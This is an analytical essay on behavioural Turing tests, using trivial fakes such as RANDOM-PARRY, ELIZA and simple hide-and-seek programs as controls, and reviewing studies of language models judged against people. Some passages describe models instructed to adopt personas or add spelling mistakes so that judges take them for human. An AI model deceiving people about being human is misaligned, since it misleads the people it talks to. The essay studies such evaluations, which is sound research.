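# Whether simple fakes can pass behavioural Turing tests, and what that shows about judging agents by similarity

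## What a behavioural Turing test measures, and why a fake is entered

In a behavioural Turing test, a judge tries to tell an imitation's behaviour from the real agent's, and the imitation passes if the judge cannot. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the original version, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to say which is which. Researchers have since applied the design to other kinds of behaviour, such as the paths people take through a video game or the places where they hide things.

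An imitation can pass a behavioural Turing test because it is good or because the test cannot detect a bad one. Cenkner, Bulitko and Spetch (2011), in *A Generative Computational Model for Human Hide and Seek Behavior*, describe two tests with this second problem. If the task is to sit in a chair, a motionless figure passes easily. If the judges of a typed conversation see only a light that comes on when someone types, they can only guess. To check for this weakness, some researchers also enter an imitation they know is bad and see whether the judges catch it.

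### The parts of a test

The real agent is the person or animal whose behaviour sets the standard, and the candidate is the model or program being compared with it. The judge, which decides between them, is usually a person but sometimes an animal, a statistic or a trained classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell real behaviour from imitations). The designer also chooses what the judge sees and what question the judge must answer, and both choices affect the result.

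The judge may see a transcript, a recording or a live encounter. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) proposes a nonverbal test for robots and other embodied agents, in which the judge interacts with the agent for one minute and then says whether a human operator or a program controls it. *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (2010) describes a trade-off between using players and spectators as judges. Players can actively test a character, while spectators can concentrate on it and notice more detail.

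Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, found that judges who asked their own questions did much better than judges who read finished conversations. The readers were right about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The live judges questioned a person and the chatbot GPT-3.5 Turbo, and identified the two correctly every time. Questioning alone may not account for the gap, because the live judges also chose the topics, and the human participants typed on phones, so the timing of replies may have been a clue. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a formal treatment of the test for any two agents, notes that a candidate ought to behave like the real agent in infinitely many situations. Testers cannot try them all, and an interactive test lets an agent choose which ones to try.

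Colby and Hilf (1973), in *How to Use and How Not to Use Turing-Like Tests*, point out that Turing described two games. In the famous one, the judge says which of two parties is the machine. In the other, the judge tries to say which party is a woman, presumably without knowing that a computer may be taking part. The program succeeds in that game if judges go wrong as often with it as they do with a man pretending to be a woman, so the standard is a human impostor's success rate, however high or low that is.

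### Three formats and the detection rate

In the simplest format, the judge sees one sample at a time and labels it real or imitated. The detection rate is the share of labels that are correct. A judge who guesses scores 50% on average when real and imitated samples are equally common.

The overall rate doesn't show whether judges favour one answer. In *BEAGLE* (Zhang et al., 2026), a study of a program that simulates students at work, 71 people each watched 12 recordings, half of them real. They recognised 62.2% of the real recordings but only 43.4% of the simulated ones, because they tended to answer "real". The average of the two figures is 52.8%. Someone who always answered "real" would recognise all of the real recordings and none of the simulated ones, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing. Both figures are therefore worth reporting, as *BEAGLE* does alongside the average.

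Side-by-side comparison removes this bias because the judge knows that exactly one of the two samples is real. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges hold two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then pick the human. They report a win rate, which is the share of games in which the judge picked the program. The detection rate is 100% minus the win rate. Their most successful program was GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture. It won 73% of its games, for a detection rate of 27%. A rate so far below 50% means that the judges could tell the two apart but usually mistook the program for the human, so the program succeeded as an impostor. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, used the same format with pairs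 of videos and also asked judges to rate their certainty on a five-point scale.

In the remaining format, judges rate the replies and never have to name the machine. Colby and Hilf used it on PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. When they sent psychiatrists a pair of transcripts and asked which came from the machine, 21 of the 41 who replied (51%) were right. They then asked other psychiatrists to rate the replies on twelve scales, such as anger, delusions and suspiciousness, and found significant differences between PARRY and the patients on seven of them. Whether PARRY passed therefore depended on what the judges were asked. The ratings were also more useful to PARRY's builders, who learned from them that the program needed to understand language better.

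A pass in either of the first two formats usually means that the researchers looked for a difference and did not find one, which happens easily in a small study. Colby and Hilf calculated from their 41 replies, with 95% confidence, that between 35.9% and 66.5% of all psychiatrists could have identified PARRY, so their result is compatible with two psychiatrists out of three spotting the program. *BEAGLE* addressed this problem with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a stated margin. But an equivalence test cannot make up for inattentive judges or uninformative recordings, because a few thousand blind guesses would also average very close to 50% and satisfy it. The viewers in that study saw only real recordings and BEAGLE's own, so their answers do not show whether they would have caught a crude simulation.

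### The trivial fake

A trivial fake is a deliberately simple generator that lacks what the test is meant to detect. Examples are a chatbot that picks its replies at random and a random walk, a path in which chance decides each step, without goal or memory. The simplest hide-and-seek player that Cenkner and colleagues built chose hiding places at random and joined them with smooth curves. Jones and Bergen entered ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to make sure that their judges could recognise a human when the competing machine was weak. They had preregistered the prediction that judges would identify ELIZA as a machine in an earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024).

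A fake is closely related to a baseline, which is a simple generator whose score shows how much of the candidate's score is easy to get. Researchers enter a baseline to help interpret the candidate's score and a fake to check the test, but one program can do both.

Laboratories check medical tests in much the same way. *Evaluation of BacLite Rapid MRSA* concerns a screening test for bacteria that resist the antibiotic methicillin. With each batch of samples, the researchers processed a resistant strain, which should test positive (the positive control), and a strain known to lack the resistance, which should test negative (the negative control). A wrong result on either one voided the whole run. In a behavioural Turing test, the real agent's samples are the positive control and the trivial fake is the negative control, since it is known not to be the real agent and the test should reject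 it. The result on the positive control matters too, because judges do not always accept real behaviour as real. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' study identified conversations between two people as human only 64% of the time.

When a candidate and a trivial fake go through the same test, there are four possible outcomes.

| Candidate | Trivial fake | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | The result is informative: the test can catch a bad imitation and did not catch the candidate |
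| passes | passes | The test is insensitive, and the candidate's pass carries little weight |
| fails | passes | The test may reward something other than likeness to the real agent |
| fails | fails | The test is sensitive, and the candidate is inadequate |

Jones and Bergen's experiment produced two of these outcomes. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, so the judges could recognise a weak imitation, which makes GPT-4.5's success informative. GPT-4o, a language model given only minimal instructions, won 21% and also failed. Colby and Hilf's test proved insensitive, because psychiatrists did no better than chance against RANDOM-PARRY, a version of PARRY that replied at random.

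Sensitivity here means a test's ability to detect a real difference, and it comes in degrees. Judges who catch ELIZA have shown that they can notice a difference as large as the one between ELIZA and a person. They may still miss a subtler imitation that the best possible judge would catch. That judge's detection rate follows from how much the imitation's behaviour overlaps with a person's.

A candidate could fail a behavioural Turing test that a fake passes. For example, judges who treat typing errors as a sign of humanity might prefer a program that inserts errors at random to one that converses well. GPT-4o came close to this when it did no better than a far less capable chatbot from the 1960s. The judges in that experiment explained their verdicts mostly by style, the flow of the conversation and personality, and much less often by knowledge or reasoning. A test can therefore respond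 to real differences without measuring what its designers intended.

That second requirement is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) held that researchers must investigate it whenever no accepted criterion fully defines the quality in question. Human-likeness is such a quality. Testers know which samples came from a person, but they have no independent measure of how human-like a candidate is.

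One kind of evidence for construct validity is discriminant validity, which a measure has if it separates the property it is meant to measure from other properties. One way to check for this is to compare tests with one another. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a test's findings should correlate with those of tests for similar phenomena, and only with those. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and found that some benchmarks don't meet this standard. For example, one benchmark meant to measure bias ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did.

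The second way is to try the test on groups whose status is already known. The *Known groups method* page on StrokEngine, a stroke-rehabilitation site, describes this as checking that a test separates people who have a trait from people who do not. The statistician Martin Bland notes that this ability, too, is often called discriminant validity. A trivial fake supplies this second kind of evidence, with the real agent as one known group and the fake as the other.

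### Three readings of a pass

When the candidate passes and the fake fails, researchers have drawn at least three different conclusions, which need different amounts of evidence.

On the most modest reading, a pass shows that the behaviour looks believable to judges of this kind under these conditions. *Learning to Play* (2026) raises the problem that Turing's test checks whether people think a machine behaves like a human being, but doesn't directly check whether it behaves intelligently. For some purposes, believability is enough. A game designer wants characters that players find convincing, and someone worried about impersonation wants to know whether a program can take a person's place unnoticed.

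A stronger reading is that the candidate's behaviour has the same statistical properties as the real agent's. Believability does not imply this. Zhang and colleagues showed people captions for photographs, and the judges recognised only 46% of the machine-written ones. A simple classifier, using a numerical representation of the text and without seeing the photographs, recognised 83% of them, and it was also better than the judges at recognising captions written by people. The classifier had trained on labelled examples and the judges had not, so the comparison is weak evidence about human ability, but it does show that the two sets of captions differed. Whether a test detects such differences also depends on which features it compares, where a feature is a quantity computed from behaviour, such as sentence length or the length of a path. When the same researchers compared the texts on word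 length, sentence length, punctuation and parts of speech, they found no clear and systematic difference. A candidate can therefore match the real agent on every measured feature and still differ on others.

The most ambitious reading of a pass is that the same mechanism produced the person's behaviour and the program's. Cenkner and colleagues come close to this claim when they say that a pass validates the model of hiding and seeking inside their program. Yet their most elaborate player moved by rotating and scaling stretches of recorded human movement to fit its route. Judges who accept this player are partly accepting the movements of real people, and nobody thinks that people cross a room by adapting recordings of other people's movements. Colby and Hilf were more cautious about their own program, and wrote that useful tests "do not prove a model, they probe it for its sensitivities."

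A fake that passes weakens some of these readings more than others. It does not weaken the claim about believability, because if judges accept a random walk as an animal's path, the random walk is believable to those judges. It weakens the claim about data, because the test failed to detect a difference that its designers built in, and it weakens the claim about mechanism most, because judges accepted the output of a generator whose mechanism is known to be wrong.

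## Random replies and ELIZA in conversation tests

In the early 1970s Colby and Hilf entered a trivial fake in a test of conversation, and it passed. Half a century later Jones and Bergen entered the chatbot ELIZA in similar tests, and judges recognised it as a machine more than three-quarters of the time. The ratings from the earlier test show that the psychiatrists judging it noticed how odd the fake was, but they expected odd replies from the kind of person it was imitating.

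### PARRY and the psychiatrists

*Validation* (1973), a draft chapter from the PARRY project, describes how the builders of PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient, collected its conversations. Eight psychiatrists each conducted two interviews by teletype, one with PARRY and one with a patient whom hospital staff had diagnosed as paranoid. The interviewers understood that the teletype was meant to remove cues such as tone of voice. Nobody told them until afterwards that one of the patients might be a computer model, though some suspected it. An assistant corrected misspellings in messages to PARRY, because the program could not handle them, but did not edit its replies. After each reply, the interviewer rated how paranoid it was, from 0 to 9, and how paranoid the patient seemed overall.

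The builders then mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists, and 33 returned usable ratings. Each set contained interviews with PARRY, a paranoid patient and a patient who was not paranoid. The last interview was a negative control, because a high rating for PARRY would have meant nothing if the psychiatrists had found paranoia in any teletype interview. They rated the non-paranoid patients zero for paranoia almost every time.

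Leaving out ties, interviewers and readers rated PARRY the more paranoid of the pair 15 times and the patient 20 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this near-balance came from averaging two versions of the program. The "strong" version, which had a system of delusions, came across as more paranoid than the patients, while the "weak" version, which was merely suspicious, came across as less paranoid. The comparison was also narrow, because only three patients took part and one of them sat for six interviews.

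Until then, nobody had asked the judges to identify a computer. Colby and Hilf doubted they would learn much from doing so, but tried it because colleagues in artificial intelligence were curious. They gave judges one transcript from PARRY and one from a patient and asked which was the machine, which they called the machine-question. Psychiatrists were right about half the time. Because the psychiatrists knew little about computers, the team also wrote to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right, so expertise in computers did not help.

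### The random version

To find out whether the machine-question could expose a bad imitation, the team built one called RANDOM-PARRY, described in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973). It issued sentences from PARRY's stock at random, whatever the interviewer asked. Each sentence on its own still sounded like a suspicious patient. The program lacked only a connection between question and answer. This made it a well-chosen fake, because judges who failed to catch it would be missing the absence of something essential to conversation.

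Two psychiatrists interviewed RANDOM-PARRY. The team paired the transcripts with patient interviews and sent them to 200 psychiatrists, 69 of whom answered the question of which interview was with the machine. Only 34 of the 69 (49%) were right. *Validation* concludes that when a random model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak."

Colby and Hilf's confidence interval for this result seems to contain an error. They give 39% to 63% as the share of all psychiatrists who would identify the machine, but that range is centred on 51%, the share who answered wrongly. The same calculation for the 34 right answers gives 37% to 61%. The correction does not change their conclusion, but 69 replies are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot even this program.

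The same mailing also included a request to rate the replies on several scales, which the authors call the dimension-question. The random program stood out in these ratings. The table gives the mean ratings on the four scales for which the memo compares all three speakers. These are linguistic noncomprehension (failure to understand language), thought disorder (disorganised thinking), bizarreness, and organic brain syndrome (an older term for mental impairment with a physical cause). A t value is the difference between two means divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 rarely arise by chance.

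| Scale | Patients, PARRY | t | Patients, RANDOM-PARRY | t | PARRY against RANDOM-PARRY, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic noncomprehension | 0.7, 2.2 | 5.28 | 0.5, 2.8 | 4.51 | 1.39 |
| Thought disorder | 2.3, 3.8 | 3.60 | 3.0, 5.9 | 8.18 | 3.87 |
| Bizarreness | 2.3, 3.5 | 3.28 | 2.4, 4.9 | 6.05 | 2.76 |
| Organic brain syndrome | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.9, 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

Psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY far higher than the patients on thought disorder and bizarreness, with PARRY in between and significantly different from both. Ratings for organic brain syndrome hardly differed, so the psychiatrists were not just rating RANDOM-PARRY higher on everything.

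PARRY and RANDOM-PARRY did not differ significantly on linguistic noncomprehension, although one would expect a program that ignores every question to do much worse on this scale than one that processes them. This does not prove that they were equally bad, especially as only 25 psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY on it, against 43 for PARRY. But the ratings give no firm evidence that processing the interviewer's words made PARRY seem to understand them. Colby and Hilf say that PARRY performed significantly better than the random version, but their own figures do not support that for this scale.

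The standard error and the number of raters allow an estimate of how much the difference in thought-disorder ratings varied between psychiatrists. If it followed a bell curve, about 19 in 20 of them rated RANDOM-PARRY as more disordered than the patient. Someone who named the more disordered speaker as the machine would therefore have been right nearly every time, but the psychiatrists who answered the machine-question were right half the time. Apparently they saw the disorder and did not take it as a sign of a machine.

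### Was the machine-question too coarse?

Colby and Hilf concluded that the machine-question is "too coarse and insensitive a test" and that model builders should ask for ratings instead. This is good advice, but coarseness is a less convincing explanation of why RANDOM-PARRY passed. The question "which of these two speakers is more disordered?" also has only two possible answers, yet on the estimate above it would have separated the fake from the patients very well. The machine-question worked badly because it required psychiatrists to know how a machine would go wrong, and few of them can have had any idea in 1973.

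They did know how patients' answers can go wrong. *Validation* records one interviewer's comments while questioning the strong version of PARRY about the criminal underworld. Asked whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, the program replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist recognised this as a non sequitur and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. When an earlier reply made no sense, the psychiatrist remarked that the question had not worked very well. A real patient in the same study, asked what would help him, said that he was sleepy and then made a cryptic remark about the number of letters in someone's last name. The interviewer's comments show how readily a clinician can find a motive behind a reply that has none. They cannot show how readers who knew they were judging a program arrived at their answers, because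 the interviewers did not know this.

The experiment has other weaknesses. About two thirds of the psychiatrists who received RANDOM-PARRY's transcripts never answered the machine-question, and those who felt sure of the answer or had time to spare may have been more likely to reply. All 69 replies were also about conversations conducted by just two interviewers. If those conversations happened to reveal little, sending them to more psychiatrists would not have helped. The team also did not send RANDOM-PARRY's transcripts to the computer scientists, who might have recognised a program that draws sentences at random.

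The judges also read the interviews instead of conducting them. The interviewers were psychiatrists trying to make a diagnosis, who had no reason to repeat a question or say something absurd to test the response. Colby and Hilf accepted that judges who conducted the interviews themselves might identify PARRY, but thought the experiment would take too much effort for what they would learn from it.

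The random version supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, but still a damaging one. When asked the machine-question about these transcripts, these judges did not detect a program that ignored everything people said to it. But later experiments with ELIZA show that asking judges to find the machine can work.

### ELIZA as a control

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that looks for keywords in each sentence it receives. The keywords trigger rules for taking the sentence apart, and a second set of rules reassembles the pieces into a reply. The program can also reply when it finds no keyword. ELIZA is a less extreme fake than RANDOM-PARRY because its replies depend on what the other person has typed, though it has no knowledge of what the words mean.

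People nevertheless attributed understanding to ELIZA, and the tendency to do this with simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect. This tendency makes ELIZA a useful control. According to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, a program can do well either because it imitates people expertly or because the judges are credulous. ELIZA's score measures how well a program can do through credulity alone. ELIZA also serves as a manipulation check, which confirms that the experiment can detect a difference when there is one.

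*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a large public game, *Human or Not?*, in which players chatted for two minutes and identified programs correctly only 60% of the time. The game had no baseline, so this result could mean that the programs were convincing or that the players were paying little attention.

Their own first test ran on a public website, where a visitor questioned one partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person. They analysed 4,730 games, 171 of them with ELIZA. The visitors were unpaid volunteers, and some of the human partners pretended to be machines for fun, which probably made people less likely to be judged human. The site also gave more games to programs that did well, so the estimates for the weak ones are less precise.

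The 2024 experiment was more tightly controlled. Each of 500 paid participants played a single game, as a judge or as a human partner, and judges were randomly assigned a type of partner. Under a rule stated in advance, GPT-4 would pass only if judges identified ELIZA better than chance and did not identify GPT-4 better than chance. Both conditions held. Judges took ELIZA for human in 22% of games (interval 15% to 31%) and GPT-4 in 54% (interval 44% to 63%).

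Jones and Bergen ran the 2025 study, which used side-by-side conversations, once with 126 psychology students at their university and again with 158 paid participants from the online platform Prolific. They analysed 1,023 games in all. A version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The table shows how often judges in the three tests took each kind of partner for human.

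| Test | Judge talked to | ELIZA | Language models | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | one partner | 22% | GPT-4 with its best instructions: 49.7% | 66% |
| *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024 | one partner | 22% | GPT-3.5: 50%; GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | a person and a program | 23% | GPT-4o: 21%; GPT-4.5 playing a character: 73% | 77% against ELIZA, 27% against GPT-4.5 |

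ELIZA's figures are almost the same in all three tests, but they do not mean quite the same thing. In 2024, judges who met a person or GPT-4 answered "human" more often than not, so GPT-4's 54% should be compared with the 67% for real people rather than with 50%. The difference between GPT-4 and people was statistically significant. If judges had met people and GPT-4 equally often, they would have been right between 56% and 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. For ELIZA, they would have been right over 72% of the time. So judges could distinguish GPT-4 from people to a small extent, despite the paper's title, and they could distinguish ELIZA much more easily. The side-by-side format of 2025 rules out a bias towards answering "human", so the comparison with 50% is fair there.

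### Why some judges chose ELIZA

In the 2023 test, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, passed for human in more than one game in five. It did better than every version of GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. Jones and Bergen suggest that ELIZA benefited from not sounding like a language model. It was not wordy or eager to help, and it made no factual mistakes because it offered no information. Some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI.

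Judges gave similar reasons in 2025, when several picked ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. In one game the real person was unfriendly, and the judge chose ELIZA with 87% confidence, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile." Jones and Bergen accept that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but conclude from such comments that many were relying on expectations about how machines behave. Those expectations came from recent chatbots and did not fit ELIZA. Most of the psychiatrists in 1973 had probably never talked to a chatbot, so they had little experience on which to base any expectations.

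A fake's score therefore depends partly on the judges' experience of other machines, and it can change even if the fake stays the same. This is also true of automatic judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several programs could tell which of two conversations from the 2025 study involved a machine. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right about 89% of the time overall but only 59% when the machine was ELIZA. Its makers had trained it to recognise statistical patterns in the output of language models, which ELIZA's replies do not have.

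*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* concedes that a critic could always demand a harder baseline than ELIZA, and the results from 2025 show why one might. Both groups of judges passed the manipulation check, with ELIZA winning 18% of its games against humans when students judged and 27% when Prolific participants did. The groups differed more on LLaMa-3.1, a language model from Meta, which was given only minimal instructions and won 26% of its games with the students and 47% with the Prolific participants. The Prolific judges could therefore reliably catch ELIZA but not LLaMa-3.1. The students may have had an advantage because they shared a campus and its slang with the people they were talking to.

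Among the Prolific judges, GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions won 42% of its games. This was not significantly below chance, so it would have passed under the 2024 rule, whereas ELIZA scored well below chance. But GPT-4.5's score was not significantly better than ELIZA's either, as there were too few data to distinguish it from a person's level or from ELIZA's. Jones and Bergen do not claim a robust pass for this version, and they report comparisons with both chance and ELIZA. The 2024 rule has a gap because it does not also require a candidate to do significantly better than ELIZA, a requirement this version would have failed.

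GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person, and 36% without that instruction. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) note in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that the similar character in the 2024 test resembles Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. In 2014, the organisers of a competition announced that Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its character's age and nationality may have made the judges more forgiving, and PARRY's diagnosis could have had the same effect. In each case, the character gives judges a human explanation for replies that would otherwise look like a machine's.

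Jones and Bergen answer that such tricks cannot be enough when the judge compares the program directly with a person, because the program must then seem more human than a real person. The argument is reasonable, but RANDOM-PARRY weakens it. Its judges also had a real patient's transcript for comparison, and the random program still did as well as the patient, so a side-by-side comparison helps only if the judges know which differences matter.

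### Judges who only read

RANDOM-PARRY's judges read transcripts, while ELIZA's judges held conversations, which might explain the different results. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) directly tested the effect of reading transcripts instead of conversing. In the live part, 111 students played 616 five-minute games, each with one partner. Another 50 people from the same student population then each read 50 of these conversations and gave their own verdicts. The experimenters alternated live and reading sessions to minimise other differences between the two groups.

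The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, not a significant difference. Readers were about as good as live judges at recognising people (73% against 71%) and somewhat worse at recognising machines (53% against 60%). An earlier study by the same group had found a gap of about 16 percentage points, but its readers came from a different population. The newer study's readers also agreed with the live judges' verdicts more often, 68% of the time compared with 55% in the earlier study. This suggests part of the earlier gap came from differences between the people judging rather than from the lack of interaction.

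Readers identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, which is the important figure for comparison with RANDOM-PARRY. People can evidently catch a crude fake from a transcript alone. These readers could not ask their own questions, but they could read the answers to questions that somebody else had asked in order to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf's readers had diagnostic interviews, in which odd answers were to be expected. No experiment has separated these two influences, for example by having readers judge ELIZA in conversations where nobody suspected a machine.

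The small difference between live judges and readers also seems to conflict with the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which live judges made no mistakes and readers barely beat chance. In that study, however, the two groups differed in more than whether they could ask questions. The students in *Judging the Judges* may also have made poor use of their freedom to ask questions. Rathi and colleagues suggest that live judges may not have known which questions would be most revealing. The other tests provide some support for this. Over a third of the judges in the 2024 test made small talk, and only 13% asked about knowledge or reasoning, although verdicts were correct 78% of the time when judges asked about logic and mathematics. In 2025 the most accurate judges were the few who said something strange to see how the partner would react, or who told it to ignore its instructions. These are correlations,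 and the judges who thought of such questions may have been better at the task anyway.

Readers took GPT-4o for human 84% of the time when it was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, significantly more often than they took real people for human. With minimal instructions, it passed as human 30% of the time. The same readers recognised ELIZA as a program, so inattention cannot explain their verdicts on GPT-4o.

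### Longer conversations

Judges in the 2025 study had five minutes per game, which is a short time in which to expose a machine, and they typically exchanged only eight messages. Temtsin and colleagues argue that the limit is based on a misreading of Turing, who mentioned five minutes in a prediction, not as a rule. They ran 37 games without a time limit at a university in New Zealand, and these lasted 14 minutes on average. In each, a judge questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier model than GPT-4.5. All but one of the judges (97%) identified the program.

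They also ran 37 games of Turing's other version, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Sixteen of those judges (43%) were right. GPT-4-Turbo therefore did far worse than both a human impostor and chance.

The program's instructions may have mattered as much as the extra time. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, and judges in the other studies often gave formality as a reason for suspecting a machine. They also used an older model and judges who had no expertise in AI. They had a trivial fake, RandomBot, which replied with a few stock phrases about rugby and being hungry, but they used it only to let participants practise with the chat window. They hardly needed it as a control, because judges caught GPT-4-Turbo in 36 games out of 37, which is itself evidence that the test can detect a machine.

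No single study has found that longer conversations reliably produce better verdicts. Duration did not predict correct answers in the New Zealand games. Hager and colleagues analysed 557 pairs of conversations from the 2025 study and found that human judges stayed near chance at most lengths, though there were few very long conversations. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked readers to pick out real online discussions among several people, found no significant effect of length. Accuracy seemed to rise up to a moderate length and then fall, but the evidence for that pattern was weak.

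Speech gives judges more evidence than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. Judges took human speakers for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but took no system for human more than 38% of the time in either language. Here too, the length of the dialogue made no significant difference.

These findings do not show that more time is useless, because judges who decide for themselves when to stop are likely to finish early with an obvious machine and keep going when they are unsure. The longest conversations therefore tend to be the hardest cases. The New Zealand games fit this explanation. Judges who had to tell a man from a woman took 24 minutes on average, ten minutes longer than those looking for a computer, and were wrong far more often. To measure how much extra time helps, researchers would have to assign different time limits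 at random and test ELIZA, or a slightly better program, at each limit.

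## People and fish as judges of recorded movement

Cenkner and colleagues wanted to build a program that hides and looks for objects the way people do, and to show that a simple program could not pass their test for it. They built four programs of differing complexity and asked judges to tell each program's movements from human players'. The simplest program failed and the most complex passed. But a comparison of all four suggests that the hiding half of the test measured how the programs walked more than where they hid things.

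### Four hide-and-seek programs

The researchers first recorded 1,071 psychology students moving through two virtual rooms in the video game *Half-Life 2*. One room was a plain rectangle and the other copied a real laboratory. Each had more than 70 black floor tiles where a player could hide an object. In the hiding task, students hid three objects and tried to make them hard for others to find. In the seeking task, students checked tiles until they had found three hidden objects or a minute had passed.

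A program that does these tasks must choose tiles and move between them, and the researchers wrote a simple and an advanced method for each. The simple method for choosing picked tiles at random. The advanced one drew on the students' recorded choices, which showed, for example, that people tend to pick a tile near the last one and to carry on in a straight line. The simple method for moving followed smooth curves that avoided the furniture, and the advanced one joined up reshaped stretches of the students' paths. Pairing each way of choosing with each way of moving gave four programs.

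| | Tiles chosen at random | Tiles chosen from human data |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in smooth curves | A1 | A2 |
| Moves along reshaped human paths | A3 | A4 |

The human data always came from one room and the program performed in the other, so it could not replay what people had done there.

Another 96 students served as judges. Each labelled 40 videos "human" or "computer", and saw people and one of the programs. The videos showed the movement from above at double speed. Half came from each task, and about half showed people. Before each set of ten, the judge watched five videos identified as human. The researchers did not tell the judges what proportion of the rest showed people, or how well they were doing.

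Judges did no better than chance with A4, but they reliably distinguished A1 from people. Cenkner and colleagues give the detection rates only in a chart with a scale from 45% to 75%, so judges detected even A1 no more than 75% of the time. In *Passing a Hide and Seek Turing Test*, Cenkner (2012) reports a larger version with 288 judges, 48 for each of six programs, and finds the same pattern among the original four.

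The first study overstates the confidence level for its finding that A1 was easier to detect than A4 in the hiding task. It reports 99.9992% confidence, based on a t value of 3.563 with 44 degrees of freedom. That t value corresponds to a probability of about 0.0009 that chance alone would produce so large a difference, or 99.91% confidence. The researchers may have subtracted 0.0009 from 100 without first converting it to a percentage. Their figure for the seeking task, 99.08%, is correct, as are those in the larger study, where the t values were 3.129 for hiding and 4.750 for seeking. The error doesn't change the conclusion that judges found A1 easier to detect.

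### Two conditions for a meaningful test

Cenkner and colleagues entered simple programs because they thought a test of this kind had to meet two conditions. The task had to be rich enough for a simple program to fail, and the judges had to see enough to make an informed decision. Their example of sitting in a chair fails the first condition, and the light that shows only when someone types fails the second.

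These faults need different remedies. A person sitting still in a chair does very little that a dummy does not, so a better view would not help and the designer must set a harder task. The typed conversation is already hard enough, so the designer need only let the judges read it. A fake's success does not show which condition the test violated. But if a fake fails, as A1 did, the test must have met both conditions, at least for differences as large as the one between that fake and a person.

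In the hiding task, judges found it significantly harder to detect programs that moved along reshaped human paths than programs that moved in smooth curves. How a program chose its tiles made no significant difference. A3 hid its objects under tiles picked at random, yet judges did not catch it significantly more often than A4, which imitated people's choices. A3 resembles RANDOM-PARRY in that both combined convincing pieces in a random order.

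A4's pass in the hiding task is therefore weak evidence that it hides things where people do. The researchers attribute this to the small number of choices, since three hiding places are often too few for judges to detect a program. The seeking task involved many more choices, and A4 was significantly harder to detect in it than each of the other three programs, including A3. The same judges, watching the same rooms, could therefore assess where the program searched much better than where it hid things. If the researchers had entered only A1 and A4, they would have seen the simple program fail both tasks and might have concluded that both tasks tested the choice of tiles.

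### How bad should a fake be?

A1 was much better than a random walk. It came in through the door, walked around the furniture, visited the tiles it had picked and left. In the hiding task it never picked the same tile twice, because the students had not done so. The first version walked onto each tile before selecting it, which almost none of the students did. Before the test, the researchers changed A1 so that it turned towards the next tile as soon as it came within two metres of the current one, the distance from which a player could select a tile.

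The repair removed an obvious giveaway, so the judges must have noticed something subtler, which makes A1's failure more informative. They may have noticed that A1 always faced the way it was going, whereas people look around. Without the repair, A1 would probably have been easier to catch, and the test would have looked more sensitive even with the same judges and videos. A designer can therefore make a test look more sensitive by using a cruder fake.

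The larger study included a program at that extreme, A5, which stood in a corner between two tiles, spinning at a constant rate and selecting them in turn until its time ran out. Judges identified 94% of its videos, which shows that they were paying attention, but not that they could detect anything less blatant. The 6% they missed gives a rough idea of how often judges answer carelessly or press the wrong button.

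Judges also recognised people more often when the other videos showed A5 than when those videos showed A1, A2 or A3, and less often when they showed A4, although the human videos were of the same kind each time. A real agent's score therefore depends partly on what judges compare it with, even when they see one sample at a time.

Cenkner tested this effect with a sixth program, A6, which spun like A5 in its first two videos in each set of ten and then behaved like A4. He wanted to see whether a false clue could push judges below chance. The judges correctly labelled 61% of the people and 35.3% of A4's videos. If they had treated spinning as the mark of a computer, they would have labelled everything else human, and so been right about all of the people and none of A4's videos.

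Cenkner suggests that judges assumed an even mixture of people and computers. Having found two computers in a set of ten, they expected three more among the remaining eight and chose them roughly at random. On average, they would then recognise 62.5% of the people and 37.5% of A4's videos, close to what they did. The two observed figures average 48%, so the judges still could not tell A4 from people. But if the researchers had reported only the 35.3%, A4 would have appeared to do much better than before. It is safer to show the fake and the candidate to separate groups of judges, as both studies did with A1 to A4, or at least to report how often judges recognised the real agent alongside each.

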